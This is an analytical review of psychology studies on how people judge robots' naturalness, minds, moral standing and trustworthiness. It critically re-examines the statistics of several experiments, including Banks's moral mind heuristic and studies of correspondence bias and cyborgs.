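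Unnaturalness had a clearer role in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI. Each person judged 12 uses, ticking whether each was risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, and then rating how acceptable it was. The researchers chose these five qualities from twelve candidates because they best predicted acceptability in a pilot study. Together the five predicted acceptability very accurately, and they were fairly independent of one another, so people were not simply calling risky uses unnatural.

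This still differs from the nature heuristic. A use can be unacceptable even if the AI does it well, and participants applied "unnatural" to the use rather than the agent. For example, a romantic relationship with a robot, one of the 100 uses, might seem unnatural because of what the human is doing. Participants also ticked the qualities just before rating acceptability, so the question itself may have brought naturalness to mind.

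Looking more like a living thing does not reliably make a robot seem natural. Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Is a soft robot more natural*, had people interact with either a soft robotic tentacle or a rigid robot of similar shape. The 94 people who completed questionnaires rated the two about equally natural and equally appealing, though robots that seemed more natural also seemed more appealing. Fenn, Estadieu and colleagues (2026), in *Informing robot design through early public engagement*, did find more favorable views of soft robots among 180 people who read descriptions of them. But everyone read about the rigid robot first, then revised their views for the soft one, adding safety, emotional comfort and adaptability as advantages.

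Neither kind of robot was alive. *The Challenge of the Yuck Factor* (2025) argues that engineered living materials, such as building materials that contain living cells, may disgust people because they blur the line between nature and technology. If so, a cyborg could lose the benefit of the nature heuristic without gaining that of the machine heuristic. The argument draws on reactions to genetically modified food and gene editing, and nobody has tested it against the two heuristics. Biohybrid Futures, a research project on robots with living parts, plans a survey that could help. It will use conjoint analysis, in which people choose between descriptions that differ in several features at once, so researchers could estimate how much living tissue counts for or against a robot and whether that depends on the robot's job.

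## Evidence on mind and moral standing

A person can think highly of an agent's work without thinking that the agent has a mind. Most people trust a pocket calculator's sums but would throw it away without guilt, and they would feel guilty about hurting a dog even though it can't add. The abstract of the 2021 experiment reports no measure of mind or moral standing, so evidence on both has to come from other studies, some by the same researchers.

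Psychologists usually divide perceived mind into agency, which covers capacities such as self-control and morality, and experience, which covers sensations such as hunger, fear, pain and joy. *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, a study of how people feel about eating a gelatin agent, describes this scheme, which Heather Gray and colleagues introduced in 2007. Gray's participants rated robots below adult humans on both dimensions, with the larger gap on experience. Experience was also more closely related to moral patiency, the belief that an agent can be benefited or harmed. Participants' ratings of how painful it would be to harm a character correlated at .85 with its perceived experience and .26 with its perceived agency. People could therefore trust a machine's work and still feel little moral concern for it.

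These are facts about the people making the judgments. *Sentient AI in robots and agents* warns that people's impressions of a system's mind are not evidence that it is sentient. *Robots and AI are not one moral category* calls the impression "moral appearance" and distinguishes it from moral status.

### Mind, morality and trust as one judgment

People usually judge another person's mind, morals and trustworthiness separately, since an intelligent person may be dishonest. In earlier studies of robots, these judgments tended to rise and fall together. Banks suggested that people meeting a robot for the first time make them all at once, using a shortcut she called the moral mind heuristic. She set three conditions for the heuristic: the judgments must rise and fall together, a prime must be able to strengthen them, and they must influence some further judgment.

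In her first study, 422 Americans read a line that affirmed or denied one attribute of a robot: mind, moral agency, moral patiency or trustworthiness. They then watched a video in which the robot, a human-sized machine named Ray, introduced itself. Participants rated Ray from 1 to 7 on whether it had a mind, was capable of morality, could experience pain and was trustworthy. Each rating correlated with the other three, with coefficients between .174 and .514. Squaring these coefficients shows that any two ratings shared about 3% to 26% of their variation, so some of the links were weak.

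Ratings rose when the line affirmed an attribute and fell when it denied one. The choice of attribute made no significant difference overall (p = .058), and Banks took this as support for a single combined judgment. That reading is generous, because the result is so close to the usual cutoff of .05. Each attribute also got its highest and lowest ratings from people whose line had mentioned it, which suggests that participants were partly judging the four attributes separately.

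In the second study, another 400 Americans first evaluated a magazine cover, which served as a prime, in what they took to be an unrelated task. Some saw a *Popular Science* cover about good and decent robots, and others saw a fashion cover with Kylie Jenner. Participants then watched either Ray or a woman who gave nearly the same speech and imitated the robot's manner. On the average of the four ratings, Ray scored 2.83 after the fashion cover and 2.99 after the robot cover. The woman scored 5.68 after the fashion cover and 5.33 after the robot cover.

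The cover's effect did depend on the agent (p = .032), but this interaction explained only half a percent of the variation. About two-thirds of the interaction came from the woman's score, which fell by 0.35, while the robot's rose by 0.16. If a prime about moral robots works by making a shortcut about robots easier to use, it should mainly affect judgments of the robot. Perhaps the woman seemed less impressive after a cover praising robots. The four ratings were slightly more consistent with one another for the woman than for the robot, although Banks had predicted the opposite. A general good or bad impression, which affects every answer about anybody, would explain that pattern without a shortcut specific to robots.

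### How close people would let a robot come

Banks's further judgment was social distance, which she measured with the Common Social Distance Scale that she and Autumn Edwards published in 2019. Its three items ask how close people would be comfortable getting to an agent:

- physically, from standing next to it to no closeness at all;
- in a relationship, from significant other to no relation;
- in conversation, from sharing deep secrets to not talking.

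Each item is scored from 1 to 6, and a higher score means more distance. People wanted more distance from Ray (3.40) than from the woman (2.75).

Banks used a mediation analysis, with the combined rating as the middle step. Among people who saw the fashion cover, replacing the woman with the robot lowered the combined rating by 2.851 points, and each point of that rating went with 0.413 less distance:

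indirect effect = (−2.851) × (−0.413) ≈ 1.18

total effect = 1.18 + (−0.438) ≈ 0.74

The direct effect of −0.438 is negative, which means that robots elicited less distance, although Banks describes it as more. People kept farther from the robot overall because they rated its mind, morals and trustworthiness so low. If a robot and a human had the same combined rating, the model predicts that people would want to be closer to the robot.

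The averages confirm this reading. For people who saw the robot cover, the same sum is 0.966 − 0.391, or about 0.58, and the midpoint between that and 0.74 is close to the observed gap of 0.65. If the direct effect had been positive, the gap would have been more than twice as large. The prediction about equal ratings is still shaky, because few robots scored as high as the average human. Banks also reports that the prime changed the direct effect, but the difference was only 0.046 (p = .802), which is not evidence of a change.

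### When the robot was in the room

In the third study, 42 students met either Ray or the woman in person. None of the four ratings of the robot correlated significantly with any other, so they no longer formed a coherent measure, and Banks abandoned the planned analysis. The prime had no effect, as scores averaged 3.50 with it and 3.49 without it.

Banks suggests that a competing shortcut, the machine heuristic, may have worked against seeing Ray as mindful and moral. Students remarked on the hiss of the robot's air-driven "muscles" and on its staring or darting eyes, and these reminders of machinery could have activated the heuristic. This is the most direct link between Banks's work on mind and the 2021 experiment, but it remains a guess because she did not measure the machine heuristic in the third study.

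More ordinary explanations are possible. Two-thirds of the students majored in information science, and half identified as Asian, whereas the earlier participants were American residents recruited online. The magazine cover was a black-and-white printout this time, and the questionnaire was on paper, so its items appeared in a fixed order.

The sample was also very small. If about 21 students met the robot, a correlation had to reach roughly .43 to be significant. Correlations among the robot's ratings in the second study ranged from .236 to .622, so some of them would probably not have been significant in the third study even if the underlying relationships were just as strong. The third study casts doubt on whether the heuristic is stable in live encounters, but it is too small to show that the heuristic disappears there.

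### Does a robot mean what it says?

People may describe a robot in mental terms without thinking it has much of a mind. The 2021 post hoc analysis suggested that an agent's category affects how people interpret its behavior. In *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, Edwards and Edwards tested whether people take a speech as a sign of what the speaker believes. People tend to do this with human speakers even when someone else assigned the position, which psychologists call the correspondence bias.

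In the experiment, published in January 2022, researchers analyzed answers from 231 Americans who supported legal medical marijuana. Each participant watched either a graduate assistant or Pepper, a humanoid robot, give a one-minute speech for or against legalization. The researchers told participants that the speaker had either chosen the position or been assigned it. Participants rated what they thought the speaker truly believed, from 1 (opposes legalization) to 7 (supports it).

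| Speaker and position | Chosen | Assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Human, for | 5.72 | 5.31 |
| Human, against | 3.81 | 4.00 |
| Robot, for | 5.91 | 5.63 |
| Robot, against | 2.62 | 2.48 |

When the position was assigned, the belief participants attributed to the human differed by 1.31 points depending on which side the speech took, and the belief they attributed to the robot differed by 3.15. Participants were also more confident that they knew the robot's belief (4.95 out of 7, against 4.42 for the human).

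Edwards and Edwards suggest that people may give these ratings because they see no gap between what a robot does and what it believes, whereas they know that a human can privately disagree with their own speech. If so, the "attitude" people rate is just the robot's programmed behavior, and a high rating is weak evidence that they credit the robot with an inner life or with firmer convictions than a human's. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, distinguishes more generally between attributing a belief to a robot and thinking that the belief is real.

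Another explanation is that participants relied on what they knew about people's opinions. About nine in ten Americans support legal medical marijuana, so a person assigned to argue against it probably disagrees with the speech. There is no comparable statistic for robots. This would explain why participants rated the human who argued against legalization near the middle of the scale, but not the robot.

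However, the study does not clearly show that people ignored coercion. Choice made little difference to the ratings even for the human, and participants had to recall only the speaker's position, not whether it was assigned, so some may have missed or disbelieved that detail. Others evidently noticed it, because participants liked the robot that argued against legalization better when it had been assigned that position (4.71) than when it had chosen it (3.91). They were thus willing to excuse the robot for a position it had not chosen, even though they still attributed the position to it.

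### From capacities to a mind

*It feels, therefore it is* (Koban and Banks, 2023) examines the difference between attributing particular capacities to a robot and saying that it has a mind. Koban and Banks reanalyzed six studies, with a total of 967 participants, in which people had watched or met the same model of robot that Banks used. Participants gave their impressions of the robot by rating how capable it was of 20 things, such as moving on its own, feeling happy and telling right from wrong. They also made an explicit judgment by answering yes or no to whether it had a mind.

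About half said the robot had a mind. The average rating of its emotional capacities was below the midpoint in every study, so some people said it had a mind but doubted that it could feel. Emotion ratings were still the best predictor of whether someone said yes. Each extra point on the emotion scale multiplied the odds of a yes by 1.76, which would raise a 50% chance of saying yes to about 64%. Ratings of the robot's capacities for sensing and acting in the world were a weaker predictor (odds ratio 1.40), and ratings of its social and moral capacities were not a significant predictor (1.08).

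The last figure seems to conflict with the moral mind heuristic, which requires judgments of mind and morality to occur together. The two can be reconciled, because Koban and Banks entered all three kinds of capacity into the same equation. If people who think a robot can tell right from wrong also tend to think it can feel, the overlap may be counted under feeling. As in the 2021 post hoc analysis, the order is also uncertain, since people might first decide that a robot has a mind and then rate its capacity to feel accordingly.

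Both measures also relied on deliberate answers to a questionnaire. A study of robot eyes timed people's responses as well. According to PsyPost's *The presence of eyes affects perception of mind in robots*, people rated robots with eyes higher for agency and experience than robots without them. The researchers then gave 100 new participants a timed sorting task to see whether their automatic associations matched those explicit ratings.

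### Changing what the agent is made of

Giving a robot eyes makes it look more like a person but not more natural. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, define humanlikeness as the degree to which designers built an agent to mimic humans, and they separate it from the human qualities that observers read into the agent. Naturalness is different from both. A jellyfish, for example, is natural but nothing like a human. To isolate naturalness, researchers need agents that look and act alike but differ in whether they are living or manufactured.

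The philosopher Bryce Huebner made a similar comparison using four agents: a human with a human brain, a human with a computer processor, a robot with a human brain and a robot with a processor. The two mixed agents are cyborgs. Participants said whether they agreed that the agent had a simple belief, such as that 2 + 2 = 4, and whether they agreed that it felt pain. A second experiment replaced the question about pain with one about happiness.

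People credited all four agents with beliefs to a similar degree, but they rated the human with a human brain significantly higher than the other three on feeling pain. They disagreed about whether the cyborgs felt pain, which an average would not show. Of 25 participants, 11 agreed that the human with a processor felt pain and 8 disagreed. For the robot with a human brain, 9 of 23 agreed and 7 disagreed.

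Scientific American reports that people were more willing to attribute feelings to a creature with a human-looking body, even when the researchers controlled for whether it had a brain or a processor. Huebner's pairwise comparisons support this only in part. Having a human body significantly affected whether people attributed pain to an agent when both agents had brains, but not when both had processors. It did not significantly affect attributions of happiness in either case, but replacing the human's brain with a processor did. Each agent was judged by 22 to 29 people, so the experiments could easily have missed moderate effects.

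The comparison between the two human-bodied agents comes closest to isolating naturalness, because only the material inside the head differs. But the living part was a human brain, so people may have valued it for being human rather than for being natural. Testing an animal's brain in the same body would help separate the two explanations. When the philosopher Justin Sytsma asked people why a simple robot couldn't feel pain, they tended to mention that it was metal, mechanical and non-biological. Those answers suggest that the material itself matters to people, though their explanations of their judgments aren't always accurate.

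*Extraordinary entities* (Weisman, 2022) may help explain why judgments of belief and pain diverged. Adults readily explain robots in terms of goals and memories, but not in terms of biological processes such as illness and growth. If people think of pain as partly bodily, they would stop attributing pain to an agent that lost its living tissue but would still attribute beliefs to it.

People may give an artificial agent little moral protection even when they are told it has feelings. In unpublished work, Huebner and Jesse Prinz described a scientist who, without permission, switched off an android that looked and behaved like an ordinary human and erased its program. Some participants read that the android could feel pain, and others that it had hopes, fears and other emotions. On a scale from 1 (completely permissible) to 7 (morally forbidden), the two groups rated the scientist's act 3.10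 and 3.21, slightly on the permissible side. Huebner and Prinz did not test the same story with a living agent, so we can't tell how much of this leniency was due to the android being artificial.

### A cyborg among other agents

Aleksandra Łukaszewicz and Paweł Fortuna asked directly about the moral standing of a cyborg, in a study they summarize in Michałowska's *Crossing the Border of Humanity* (2022), a volume of conference papers. They presented 322 Polish citizens with a human, a cyborg, a fembot (a robot in female form), a social robot, an animal and an algorithm. Participants related these agents to 12 attributes, including love, bravery, self-control and leadership. They also judged which of two agents would deserve more punishment for causing a death, a question about moral agency, and which would be harder and more painful to hurt, a question about moral patiency.

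Łukaszewicz and Fortuna found that people treated moral status as a matter of degree and could recognize a cyborg as a moral agent. Their summary gives no scores, so it doesn't show how far the cyborg fell below the human or whether it ranked above the animal.

The set of agents includes a useful contrast between an animal, which is natural but not very humanlike, and a fembot, which is the reverse. If people were more reluctant to hurt the animal, its naturalness could be the reason, but so could their belief that animals can suffer. The 12 attributes have a different problem because they come from a list of human virtues. An animal would be rated low on leadership, for example, however pure it seemed.

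### Studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has mostly varied other features of agents. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) compared perceptions of mind and morality across a range of AIs and other entities. People attributed surprisingly high moral agency to some of the AIs, and perceived experience was relatively important to how they judged AIs morally. But a chatbot and a self-driving car differ in body, purpose and the harm they can do, so such comparisons cannot isolate the effect of what an agent is made of.

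*Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) controlled human likeness much more tightly. Its 519 participants read about robots physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans, then rated four statements about whether it would be wrong to override the robot's will, harm it, let it die or exploit it. This removes the usual objection that people care less about robots because they look or act strangely. However, every condition described robots, so the experiment had no equally humanlike organism for comparison.

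*Edible agents with perceptible minds* used an agent made of gelatin, an organic material, but the researchers varied its behavior rather than its material. They wanted to know whether people who saw more of a mind in it would be more reluctant to eat it or feel guiltier if they had to. As with the eyes, any effect would show that a cue can make an artificial thing seem more minded, but not whether a living thing with the same cue would seem more minded still.
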